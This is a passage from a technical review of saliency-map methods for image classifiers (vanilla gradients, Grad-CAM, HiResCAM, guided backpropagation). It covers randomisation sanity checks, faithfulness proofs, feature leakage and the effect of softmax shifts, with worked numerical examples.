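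In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues traced the bird's outline to the last step of integrated gradients, which multiplies the averaged derivatives by the difference between the image and the baseline. That difference doesn't depend on the weights, so it keeps the bird's shape however random the network is. Without this step, the maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM was about half as high. The SSIM figures are averages over only ten images, but the explanation follows from the formula.

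Kokhlikyan and colleagues also ran the test on a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Integrated gradients changed immediately, with or without the multiplication, which shows that a method that fails the test on images can pass it on text. The model represents each word as a long list of numbers with no visible outline, and adding up the signed scores over that list largely cancels the effect of the multiplier.

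### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture without using a classifier or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found it strikingly similar to some of them, especially those of guided backpropagation and its variants. An edge detector also outlines the bird, so someone who expects the classifier to use the bird's shape could easily mistake the outline for an explanation.

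Convolution by itself can produce this effect. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one filter at every position, followed by a ReLU and a sum. The derivative for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights at the nearby positions where the ReLU is on. In a plain area the ReLUs are either all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same derivative. Near an edge, the pattern of on and off ReLUs changes, so the derivatives change too.

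For example, take a row of pixels that jumps from 1 to 5, continuing in the same way beyond both ends, and two filters with opposite weights:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Derivative with filter (−1, 3, −1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Derivative with filter (1, −3, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both maps highlight the three pixels around the jump, although neither filter has learned anything. Both are vanilla gradient maps, so the method that passed the tests can also trace edges in a network this small. In a deep network, shattered gradients probably hide much of this structure.

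### What passing shows

A method passes if its maps change when the weights or labels do. Passing shows that the maps depend on the model, but not that they are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls both tests necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program could use a network's weights to seed a random-number generator and display the output as a heatmap. Its maps would explain nothing, but it would pass because every change to the weights would give a completely different picture.

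A method can also be redesigned to pass the tests. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) started from gradient times input. They computed a map for every class and kept a pixel only if its score for the chosen class was the highest positive or the lowest negative score of any class. In a randomised network, each class is about equally likely to have the highest or lowest score at a pixel, so with 1,000 classes the map for any one of them is almost blank. It looks nothing like the trained network's map, so the method passes. Gupta and Arora argue that comparing classes also removes pixels that matter no more to the chosen class than to others. That is a sensible aim, but passing the test doesn't show that the remaining pixels are the right ones.

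### The choice of pictures and networks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that a method can fail these tests because of the images used. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct map for a trained network would highlight the digit, and a random network's map might reasonably do the same, since random filters also respond to its strokes. ImageNet photographs, which often show a single centred object, may have the same problem. Yona and Greenfeld proposed comparing trained and random networks over several tasks, including artificial ones where the correct map covers only part of what the picture shows.

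For one such task, Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the incomplete ones. For another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition. For a third, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet to name only the espresso. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. The vanilla gradient did equally well in the last two tasks. They concluded that the revised test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between saliency methods.

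The example maps were judged by eye, but they are enough to show that guided backpropagation doesn't ignore the weights altogether. They don't refute the criticism that its maps barely change with the class, because the baboon was never a possible answer and the network could learn to filter baboons out for every class. If both animals and drinks had been possible answers, guided backpropagation might well have highlighted both photographs.

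The network also affects the result. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomised three networks that draw boxes around objects. They scored the change in the maps by eye on only 15 images, with higher scores for greater sensitivity. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. Guided backpropagation differs from the vanilla gradient only in how it treats ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two methods are by definition the same on this network.

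### Noise and strong activations

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, made two criticisms directly relevant to the results for vanilla gradients and Grad-CAM. The first is that noisy maps get better scores under the similarity measures. They proved that, if patches keep their means and don't have negative covariance, uncorrelated noise gives the lowest expected SSIM. A noisy map therefore gets an excellent score even if the noise is unrelated to the network.

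The SSIM formula shows how large this effect can be. Two unrelated patches have a covariance of 0, so if their means are equal, the score is

$$\frac{c_2}{c_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

For maps that run from −1 to 1, $c_2$ is usually 0.0036. Two unrelated patches then score about 0.02 if both are speckled, with variances of 0.1, but 0.64 if both are nearly flat, with variances of 0.001. Adebayo and colleagues used windows only 5 pixels wide, and an enlarged Grad-CAM map changes little over 5 pixels. This probably helps to explain why Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed so high and the vanilla gradient's did not. If so, SSIM is poor evidence against Grad-CAM or for the vanilla gradient.

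The second criticism is that randomising only the top layers leaves much of the network's computation intact, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. If the trained lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no layer above them can use it, whether its weights are trained or random. In Grad-CAM, for example, a cell that is zero in every feature map is also zero in the finished map, whatever the weights are.

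Strong activations also tend to remain important. Binder and colleagues considered two equal-sized groups of activations feeding a neuron with random weights. If every value in the first group is at least ten times every value in the second, their theorem implies that the second group's contribution matches or exceeds a positive contribution from the first at most about 3% of the time. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry the signal around a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a 34-layer ResNet, the class scores still correlated with the original ones, and the maps they examined barely changed. A method whose map had changed completely would have done better on the test but described the network less accurately.

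In tests of three CNNs on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation was clearly better than the vanilla gradient at identifying regions whose blurring lowers the probability of the predicted class. They accept that blurring creates unnatural images and is an imperfect test. Most of these photographs show one main object, so a map that outlines the object regardless of class could also do well. The result therefore doesn't show that guided backpropagation is good at explaining why a network predicts one class rather than another.

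They accept that a map should depend on the model's weights, but recommend using randomisation only to check whether it changes the maps at all, not to rank the methods that pass. On that basis, the original result still counts against guided backpropagation on ordinary photographs, but a low similarity score doesn't make the vanilla gradient better than Grad-CAM.

### Revised versions of the test

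Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. The first reduces the advantage of noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing the maps. It also randomises from the bottom up, so that trained lower layers can't pass their strong activations to random layers above. After averaging, vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad had much higher (worse) SSIM scores, while the scores for guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. This supports the claim that noise had made the gradient methods look better, but most of the gap remained.

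The second repair doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, which is low when most values share a bin and high when they spread out. The score is the relative rise in entropy after all the weights become random:

$$\frac{\text{entropy after} - \text{entropy before}}{\text{entropy before}}$$

If a trained network's map has 70% of its values in one bin and 10% in each of three others, its entropy is 0.94. If a random network's map has 25% in each bin, its entropy is 1.39 and the score is 0.47. A map of pure noise has about the same entropy before and after the network is randomised, so it scores close to zero instead of ranking first. But the measure ignores where the values are, so two maps that highlight opposite corners can have identical histograms. No method scored best across all the networks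 and datasets that Hedström and colleagues tried.

Researchers now use many versions of the test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes randomising the whole network, single layers, or successive layers from the top or the bottom. Quantus, a software library for such evaluations, offers three of these, and *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports results for all three. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares maps after complete randomisation using unsigned rank correlation and edge histograms, and leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and computes 1 minus the absolute correlation between the maps.

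Scores from different versions of the randomisation test aren't comparable. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomised every parameter and found that its maps from before and after had an average correlation of 0.278 across 100 photographs. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised only three layers of VGG-16, and the vanilla gradient, listed there as "saliency", scored between 0.19 and 0.42 on three similarity measures. One of the paper's own methods had a rank correlation of about 1.00, so its maps were practically unchanged. *Hidden Monotonicity* cites the known flaws of top-down randomisation and treats the test as one diagnostic among several.

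### A plant-disease classifier

Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, used the test on a small CNN that recognises diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd from photographs. The network classified 99.52% of test images correctly, but all the photographs had a uniform background and controlled lighting. Mandal and colleagues were concerned that a network could do well on such images by using the background and then fail in a field, so they made Grad-CAM maps. The maps peaked on the leaf in all eight classes they illustrated.

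For the randomisation test, Mandal and colleagues replaced the weights of the final classifier and the last stage of convolutional layers. The Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform and no longer matched the leaf. The team judged this by eye, without a similarity score, and concluded that the highlights come from the learned weights rather than from edges in the photograph.

This conclusion is reasonable for the examples they show, because an edge detector would still have outlined the leaf. But the test can't settle their original question about the background. If the network had learned to use the background, its Grad-CAM maps would also depend on the learned weights and could change just as much. The locations of the peaks in the trained network's maps are better evidence, but only to the extent that Grad-CAM is faithful on this network. In a removal test on 200 images, deleting the pixels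 that Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered the predicted probability more slowly than deleting pixels at random. Mandal and colleagues attribute this to the leaf filling most of the frame, which leaves plenty of diseased tissue visible after the highlighted part is deleted.

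## What was proved about each method, 2020 to 2024

Randomisation tests can show that a map depends on a network's weights, but not that it highlights the regions the network used. For some networks, a proof can settle whether it does, because the last steps of the calculation are simple enough to write out in full. Several papers proved such results between 2020 and 2024. The results for Grad-CAM concern its averaging of gradients, and those for the vanilla gradient concern what a derivative of the class score can mean.

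### A cell that cannot affect the score

In the 2-by-2 Grad-CAM example, the bottom-right cell scored half the maximum although both of its gradients were zero. To see what this means, suppose the network ends in one linear layer, which multiplies every value in the feature maps by its own weight and adds up the products. The derivative with respect to each value is then simply its weight. The feature maps and weights are

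$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad G^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad G^2 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.4 & 0 \\ -0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Apart from a constant, the class score is 0.8 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.8, since all the other products are zero. The bottom-right cell has a weight of zero in both feature maps, so raising its value in the first map from 2 to 8 would leave the score at 2.8. But Grad-CAM multiplies the whole first map by the average weight of 0.4, so the cell would rise from 0.8 to 3.2 in the heatmap. It would then be the brightest cell, twice as bright as the top-left cell, which contributes most to the score.

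Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced this error to the averaging step and proposed a method without it. HiResCAM multiplies each value by its own gradient and only then adds over the feature maps:

$$H^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying cell by cell. In the example, this gives

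$$\begin{pmatrix} 3.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3.2 & 0 \\ -0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The cells add up to 2.8, the class score. Each cell is how much the score would fall if both feature maps were zero at that position. After the ReLU, only the top-left cell remains.

### HiResCAM's guarantee

Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM highlights exactly the locations that raise the class score if it uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and only a single fully connected layer follows. In such a network the gradients are the final layer's weights, so HiResCAM computes the same products that the network adds up to get the score, and sums them separately at each location.

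Grad-CAM averages the gradients across each feature map, which discards any differences between positions. It therefore keeps the relative sizes of the values within a map, and either keeps all their signs or reverses them all. A network with a separate weight for every position could count a blue patch at the top of a photograph as evidence for "airliner" and one at the bottom as evidence against it, but Grad-CAM would treat both patches the same way.

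The guarantee applies to cells of the last convolutional layer, not to pixels. A cell can respond to a large part of the photograph, and HiResCAM doesn't show which pixels within that part mattered. The guarantee also doesn't extend to networks like VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers. Both methods can run on such a network, but neither is certain to highlight only relevant locations. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that gave class-specific maps with this certainty for every CNN.

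CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps from the last convolutional layer, apart from a constant factor that normalisation removes, if the network ends in global average pooling and one layer of class weights. In such a network, every position in a feature map has the same gradient, so Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients changes nothing. Standard ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet all end this way, so HiResCAM's guarantee also holds for Grad-CAM on these networks.

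The network in the CAM example had effective weights of 0.4 and −0.2 at every position and a score of 1.6. The linear network above has different weights and a score of 2.8. Grad-CAM gives both networks the same map, with 1 at the top left and 0.5 at the bottom right. That map is correct for the CAM network but wrong for the linear network, so you can't tell from a Grad-CAM heatmap alone whether averaging has distorted it.

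### The less faithful map looks better

Draelos and Carin compared the methods on photographs using variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling, so that the methods' maps could differ. They trained these networks on 7,087 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012 and a related collection, and measured the distance between each map and the locations the network had used. For the ResNet variant, Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's was 0 for every class by construction, because the reference was the same set of products that makes up a HiResCAM map. Grad-CAM's distances show that averaging the gradients changes the maps of trained networks.

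Grad-CAM outlined objects slightly better than HiResCAM. On the ResNet variant, its maps overlapped the true outlines by 31.8% on average, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. On the DenseNet variant, the gap was only half a percentage point. Online workers compared the two maps side by side for 250 combinations of image and class. For most classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. With sofas, for example, they found Grad-CAM more focused 80% of the time and HiResCAM 13% of the time.

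Anyone choosing by eye or by localisation score would therefore have picked the map that misrepresented what the network used. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with an object should never be used to judge an explanation method. Once a method has been proved faithful to the network, though, overlap can help show what the network relied on. The low overlap of the HiResCAM maps suggests that both networks relied partly on backgrounds and other objects.

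The difference could matter in medicine. In two examples from a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans, the abnormalities were in the lungs. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, but Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, which would suggest that the network had relied on the wrong organ.

### A theorem about regions a network cannot see

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, asked whether Grad-CAM would highlight a region that the network has no access to. Their theorem covers a small network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max-pooling and one linear layer. They fix the linear layer's weights at zero for the lower half of the feature maps, so the network can't see the lower half of the image, apart from a narrow strip at the border. The filters and the remaining weights are random, with mean 0 and standard deviation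 $\tau$. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score at row $i$ and column $j$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}] \ge \frac{V - 20}{\sqrt{V}} \sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}} \, \frac{\tau^2}{hw} \, \lVert m \rVert$$

Here $V$ is the number of filters, $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of the feature maps before pooling, and $h'$ and $w'$ are their height and width after pooling. The last factor, $\lVert m \rVert$, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the patch the cell responds to.

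The right-hand side is positive unless the patch is completely black. It has the same form in both halves of the image, so a bright patch gets a positive expected score whether or not it can affect the network's output.

At a position in the unseen half, Grad-CAM's average score is above zero because of its final ReLU. Grad-CAM sums the feature maps there using weights from the seen half, and these weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative. The sum is therefore positive in about half of all such networks and negative in the rest, and the ReLU turns the negative sums into zero.

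The theorem is about an average over random networks, so a particular network may well give an unseen cell a score of zero. It also doesn't directly apply to trained networks. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite theoretical work in which some networks stay close to their random starting weights during training, but not all networks do.

They also defend using a single linear layer on the grounds that this has been the usual design since ResNet. This is only partly convincing, because a standard ResNet averages each feature map before its linear layer. Averaging gives every position the same weight, so the final layer can't ignore the lower half of the image in the way the theorem requires. They planned to extend the theory to networks like ResNet.

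### A trained network with a blind strip

To test whether the effect persists after training, Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG-16. They removed its last max-pooling step, which left feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, and permanently set the first fully connected layer's weights to zero for the bottom nine rows. Cells just above those nine rows still respond to pixels lower in the image, so only the bottom 54 of its 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, have no effect on the output.

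The masked network included the correct class in its top five guesses for 87.0% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the mask. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the small drop in accuracy to ImageNet photographs being centred on their subject.

They then made two sets of 100 test images with an animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind strip. One set joined the top of one photograph to the bottom of another, and the other came from an image generator. For each map they divided the Euclidean norm of the values in the strip by the norm of the whole map. Multiplied by 100, the averages were:

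| Method | How it weights a feature map | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | by the gradient at each cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | by the class score when the map masks the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | by the fall in class score without the map | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | by the average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGradCAM | by an average gradient that favours active cells | 23.8 | 22.8 |
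| Grad-CAM++ | by positive gradients and higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | by a search for the masked image with the highest score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | by the main pattern of variation in the feature maps | 51.7 | 55.8 |

A correct map would score 0 and a uniform map would score 49. Because the measure uses squared values, a score of 22.7 means that about 5% of the map's total squared value lies in the strip.

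Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM have nearly the same problem as Grad-CAM, even though they don't use gradients. The cause is therefore that all three methods give each whole feature map a single weight, however they choose it.

The effect is easy to see in the test images because the same filters respond to both animals. Few real networks have a blind strip, and the experiment doesn't measure how often Grad-CAM makes this mistake on an ordinary VGG-16. But similar objects often appear together in real images. If an X-ray shows two similar spots and the network used only one, Grad-CAM might highlight both.

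HiResCAM scores perfectly because the masked weights make the gradient zero in the bottom nine rows of cells, so every product there is zero too. Its guarantee doesn't explain the result, because it doesn't cover a network with three fully connected layers. The zeros also keep HiResCAM from highlighting some pixels that can affect the network's score. Its enlarged map is blank over the bottom 61% of the image, but only the bottom 24% has no effect on that score. Pixels in the remaining 37% can affect it through cells higher up that respond to them.

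### Later use of these results

Only some recent papers have taken up the criticism of averaging. *CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification* (2026) turns malicious programs into images and classifies them. It uses HiResCAM to choose which squares to blank out in training images, and gives the lack of an averaging step as the method's advantage. An overview in *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) instead credits HiResCAM with more detail. HiResCAM's maps can look sharper, but they have the same number of cells as Grad-CAM's. The main reason to prefer HiResCAM is the proof about which cells contribute to the score.

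Grad-CAM's maps often contain real information about trained networks. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order lowered the predicted probability much faster than deleting them at random, with areas under the curve of 0.081 and 0.211 respectively. The margin was far smaller for the plant-disease classifier of Mandal and colleagues. When they restored pixels to a blank image, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ had areas between 0.92 and 0.94, compared with 0.902 for a random order. Neither result conflicts with the theorem, because an order can be much better than random and still rank some unused cells too high.

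Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024), in *Expected Grad-CAM*, point out that Grad-CAM also gives too little weight to a feature map whose effect on the class score is saturated, because the weights come from ordinary gradients. Their method replaces these gradients with a smoothed form of expected gradients, which use many baselines. They report better results than other CAM methods on a range of quality measures.

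Saturation is not a problem when a single linear layer follows the feature maps, because the class score can't level off. It can be a problem on VGG-16, which Buono and colleagues used in their examples. Their method still gives each feature map one weight for the whole image, so it doesn't remove the error that Draelos and Carin described.

### Different gradients for the same predictions

The results about Grad-CAM concern whether the map explains the class score, which they take as given. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, by Srinivas and Fleuret, develops the more basic objection that the class score itself contains information that has no effect on the prediction. This objection applies to the vanilla gradient in any classifier that uses a softmax.

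Suppose we add the same function of the image, $g(x)$, to every class score. The probability of class $c$ becomes

$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^g e^{S_c}}{e^g \sum_k e^{S_k}} = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

The factor $e^g$ cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every image. But the gradient of each class score changes by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything.

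For example, a classifier for two-pixel images might have two classes, "dog" with score $6x_1 - 3x_2$ and "cat" with score $2x_1$. For the image (0.5, 0.2), the scores are 2.4 and 1.0, and the probability of "dog" is 0.80. The vanilla gradient for "dog" is (6, −3), so the first pixel ranks higher. Adding $100x_2$ to both scores raises them to 22.4 and 21.0. The probability is still 0.80, but the gradient for "dog" becomes (6, 97), so the second pixel seems to matter far more than the first.

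Both gradients are correct derivatives of their class scores, but someone who wants to know why a classifier answered "dog" would get opposite rankings from two classifiers that give the same probabilities for every possible image. The usual training loss depends only on those probabilities, so it is the same for both classifiers. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a single class score and its gradient are meaningless on their own.

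Grad-CAM and HiResCAM have the same problem, because both start from the class score. In the CAM example, the class weights for the two feature maps were 1.6 and −0.8 for the first class and −0.4 and 1.2 for the second. Adding 2 to both classes' weights for the second feature map raises both scores by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. But the map for the first class changes as follows:

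$$\begin{pmatrix} 6.4 & -2.4 \\ -0.8 & 3.2 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{becomes} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 6.4 & 3.6 \\ 1.2 & 3.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top-right cell used to count against the class, and now it is the second brightest. HiResCAM's guarantee still holds, since the new map correctly divides up the new class score, but the guarantee doesn't determine which parts of the image favour one class over another.

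Differentiating the probability avoids the problem because $g$ has already cancelled. Differentiating the difference between two class scores also avoids it. In the two-pixel example, the gradient of that difference is (4, −3) before and after the change. This strengthens the case for differentiating the probability or the score difference, rather than Simonyan and colleagues' class score, to explain why a classifier chose one class over another.

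*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) also shows that gradients of the class score and gradients of the probability can give very different maps. Neither is always better. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tested explanation methods on networks with planted features. CAM methods did better with probabilities, methods like integrated gradients did better with class scores, and plain gradients sometimes did better with one and sometimes with the other.

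Using probabilities doesn't make gradients completely stable either. Srinivas and Fleuret consider adding a small, high-frequency wave, $\varepsilon \sin(mx)$, to the training loss. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by up to 10. More generally, one can alter a network's saliency maps without changing its predictions.

### Why real gradients still look meaningful

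Although gradients can be arbitrary, those of ordinary trained networks often highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that this happens because a classifier also contains an implicit model of what each class looks like. We can treat $e^{S_c(x)}$ as proportional to the probability of the picture $x$ among all pictures of class $c$. The class score is then the logarithm of this probability plus a constant, and the vanilla gradient shows which changes would make the picture more typical of the class. Such a map could highlight a dog's whole body even if the network needs only the ears to distinguish it from a cat.

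They tested this idea by training versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training objective, score-matching, that brought the implicit model closer to real pictures. Another had an objective that did the opposite, and a third had a penalty on large gradients. To check the implicit models, they changed random images step by step to raise a class score, then used a separate classifier to label the results. The label matched the intended class for 59% of images from the ordinary network, 73% with score-matching, 80% with the gradient penalty and 16% with the opposite objective.

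The quality of the vanilla gradient maps followed a similar pattern. Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels that a map ranked lowest with the average pixel value and measured how much accuracy remained. The maps from the score-matching and gradient-penalty networks did best, and those from the network with the opposite objective did worst.

A second version of the test used all four networks' maps to choose which pixels to replace, but gave the resulting images only to the ordinary network. The maps from the score-matching and gradient-penalty networks predicted the ordinary network's behaviour better than its own maps did. This supports the claim that training can improve gradient maps. It also shows a limit of the test, because a map that only highlights the object could do well for any accurate network, including one it wasn't made from.

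The explanation remains a hypothesis. Srinivas and Fleuret couldn't say why ordinary training would produce a good implicit model, or why the gradient penalty, which isn't designed to produce one, did better than score-matching in the image test. They advise against using gradients of class scores as explanations, except on networks trained with one of these two objectives. Both objectives reduced accuracy, from 78.0% to 76.6% with the gradient penalty and to 72.2% with score-matching.

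### Gradients that highlight an empty block

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested the assumption behind most uses of the vanilla gradient, that pixels with larger derivatives matter more to the prediction. It introduced a dataset called BlockMNIST, in which every image has two blocks stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten digit, which determines the image's class. The other always contains the same square with two diagonals, which reveals nothing about the class.

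A map of what determined the answer should highlight only the digit. The vanilla gradient highlighted both blocks for an ordinary ResNet-18 and a simple fully connected network. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the map for one image highlights places where useful features appear in other images.

A simple classifier shows how this can happen. Let $t$ be the value of the top block and $b$ the value of the bottom one, where a digit of the first class has value 1, a digit of the second has value −1 and the square has value 0. The score $S = t + b$ is positive for every image of the first class and negative for every image of the second, so the classifier never makes a mistake. Its gradient is (1, 1) for every image, so even when the digit is at the top, the map gives the empty bottom block the same importance as the top one.

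The gradient correctly measures the classifier's sensitivity to the bottom block, but that block contributed nothing to this answer. For a digit of the first class at the top, multiplying the gradient by the input values would give the correct scores, (1, 0), but only because the square has the value 0 in this example. In BlockMNIST the square consists of visible lines, so the multiplication wouldn't remove it completely.

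Shah and colleagues also proved that feature leakage occurs in networks with one hidden layer trained on a simplified version of BlockMNIST, as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. The vanilla gradient can therefore pass the randomisation tests and still fail to single out the digit.

Real photographs don't have a known empty block, so Shah and colleagues used a different test for them. They ranked the pixels of every image by the size of the derivative, then made one copy of the dataset with only the highest-ranked pixels and another with only the lowest-ranked. They trained a new network on each copy and subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A random ranking should give a difference of about 0, and a negative difference means the low-ranked pixels were more useful.

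They ran this test on four datasets, keeping between 5% and 100% of the pixels and averaging over five runs. For a simple network on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the result was positive at every level below 100%. Elsewhere, ordinary networks could violate the assumption badly. The test measures how useful the pixels are to a newly trained network, which may not use the same ones as the original. Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST partly because of this problem.

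Gradients were much more reliable in networks with adversarial training, which means training on images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. On BlockMNIST, the gradient maps of these networks highlighted only the digit, probably because the networks had learned not to react to small changes in the empty block, which makes the derivatives there small. Srinivas and Fleuret also found that penalizing large gradients during training improved the maps. The value of a vanilla gradient map therefore depends heavily on the network's training.

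### A definition that only the gradient satisfies

A theorem from 2022 seems to point the other way. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, set out two formal requirements for an explanation that gives each input feature a score. Qualitative faithfulness concerns the signs. If a feature has a positive score, a small increase in the feature must raise the class probability and a small decrease must lower it, and the reverse must hold for a negative score. Quantitative faithfulness concerns the sizes. If $P(x)$ is the probability, $s$ is the list of scores and $h$ is a change to the input, then

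$$P(x + h) = P(x) + h^T s + e(h), \qquad \frac{e(h)}{\lVert h \rVert} \to 0 \text{ as } h \to 0$$

In other words, the scores must predict the effect of a change, with an error $e(h)$ that shrinks faster than the change itself.

Potyka and colleagues proved that, for a differentiable classifier, the gradient of the probability is the only set of scores that meets the quantitative requirement. They also proved that no qualitatively faithful method can give a feature a score opposite in sign to its gradient.

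Take a classifier with one feature and $P = x^2$ for values between 0 and 1. At $x = 0.5$ the gradient is 1. The table compares it with a score of 1.1:

| Change $h$ | Change in $P$ | Error / $h$ with a score of 1 | Error / $h$ with a score of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.001001 | 0.001 | −0.099 |

The theorem is about ever smaller changes, and only the error in the third column shrinks towards zero, so only the gradient meets the requirement. For a change of 0.1, though, the score of 1.1 is exactly right and the gradient isn't. The requirement is the textbook definition of a gradient with the word "gradient" replaced by "score", and Potyka and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient meets it by definition.

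They also show why many classifiers could not meet a stronger requirement. A detector of unusual values might give a probability that falls from 0.56 to 0.50 as $x$ rises from −0.5 to 0, then climbs to 0.73 at $x = 1$. No single sign can describe the effect of $x$ over the whole range. Scores can be qualitatively faithful everywhere only if the probability never switches between rising and falling.

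Potyka and colleagues compared several methods' scores with the weights of logistic regression models on three small datasets with at most 30 features. The gradient had a perfect rank correlation with the weights, as it must, because the gradient of this kind of model is the weights multiplied by a constant. LIME's correlations were at least 0.976. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory, had correlations from −0.07 to 0.27. But SHAP estimates contributions rather than slopes, so disagreement with the weights doesn't necessarily make it wrong.

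None of the datasets contained images, and Potyka and colleagues limit their claims to continuous data. They attribute the noisy gradients of image classifiers to the fact that pixels take only whole-number values, which means a real change to an image is never infinitely small. So the theorem is a good argument for using gradients on data where tiny changes are meaningful, but a weaker one for using them on photographs.

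### Comparing the assumptions

The results look contradictory mainly because they use different standards of correctness:

| Result | Network it covers | What a correct map shows |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM's guarantee | One fully connected layer after the last convolution | Each cell's contribution to the class score |
| Grad-CAM in unseen regions | Random weights and one linear layer, with half of the cells masked | Nothing in regions the network can't see |
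| Shift in class scores | Any classifier with a softmax | Only what affects the probabilities |
| Feature leakage | One very wide hidden layer, trained on simplified BlockMNIST | The informative part of this image |
| Potyka and colleagues' theorem | Differentiable, with continuous inputs | The effect of very small changes |

The last two standards conflict. In the two-block example, the gradient of (1, 1) correctly predicts the effect of a small change to either block. Potyka and colleagues would count it as faithful, and would still do so if a sigmoid turned the score into a probability. It fails Shah and colleagues' standard because one of the blocks contributed nothing.

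The shift in class scores affects most vanilla gradient maps, which use the gradient of the class score. It doesn't affect Potyka and colleagues' theorem, because they use the gradient of the probability. The theorem therefore directly supports the method as Simonyan and colleagues defined it only where the two gradients rank the pixels in the same way, as in a two-class network with a single output.

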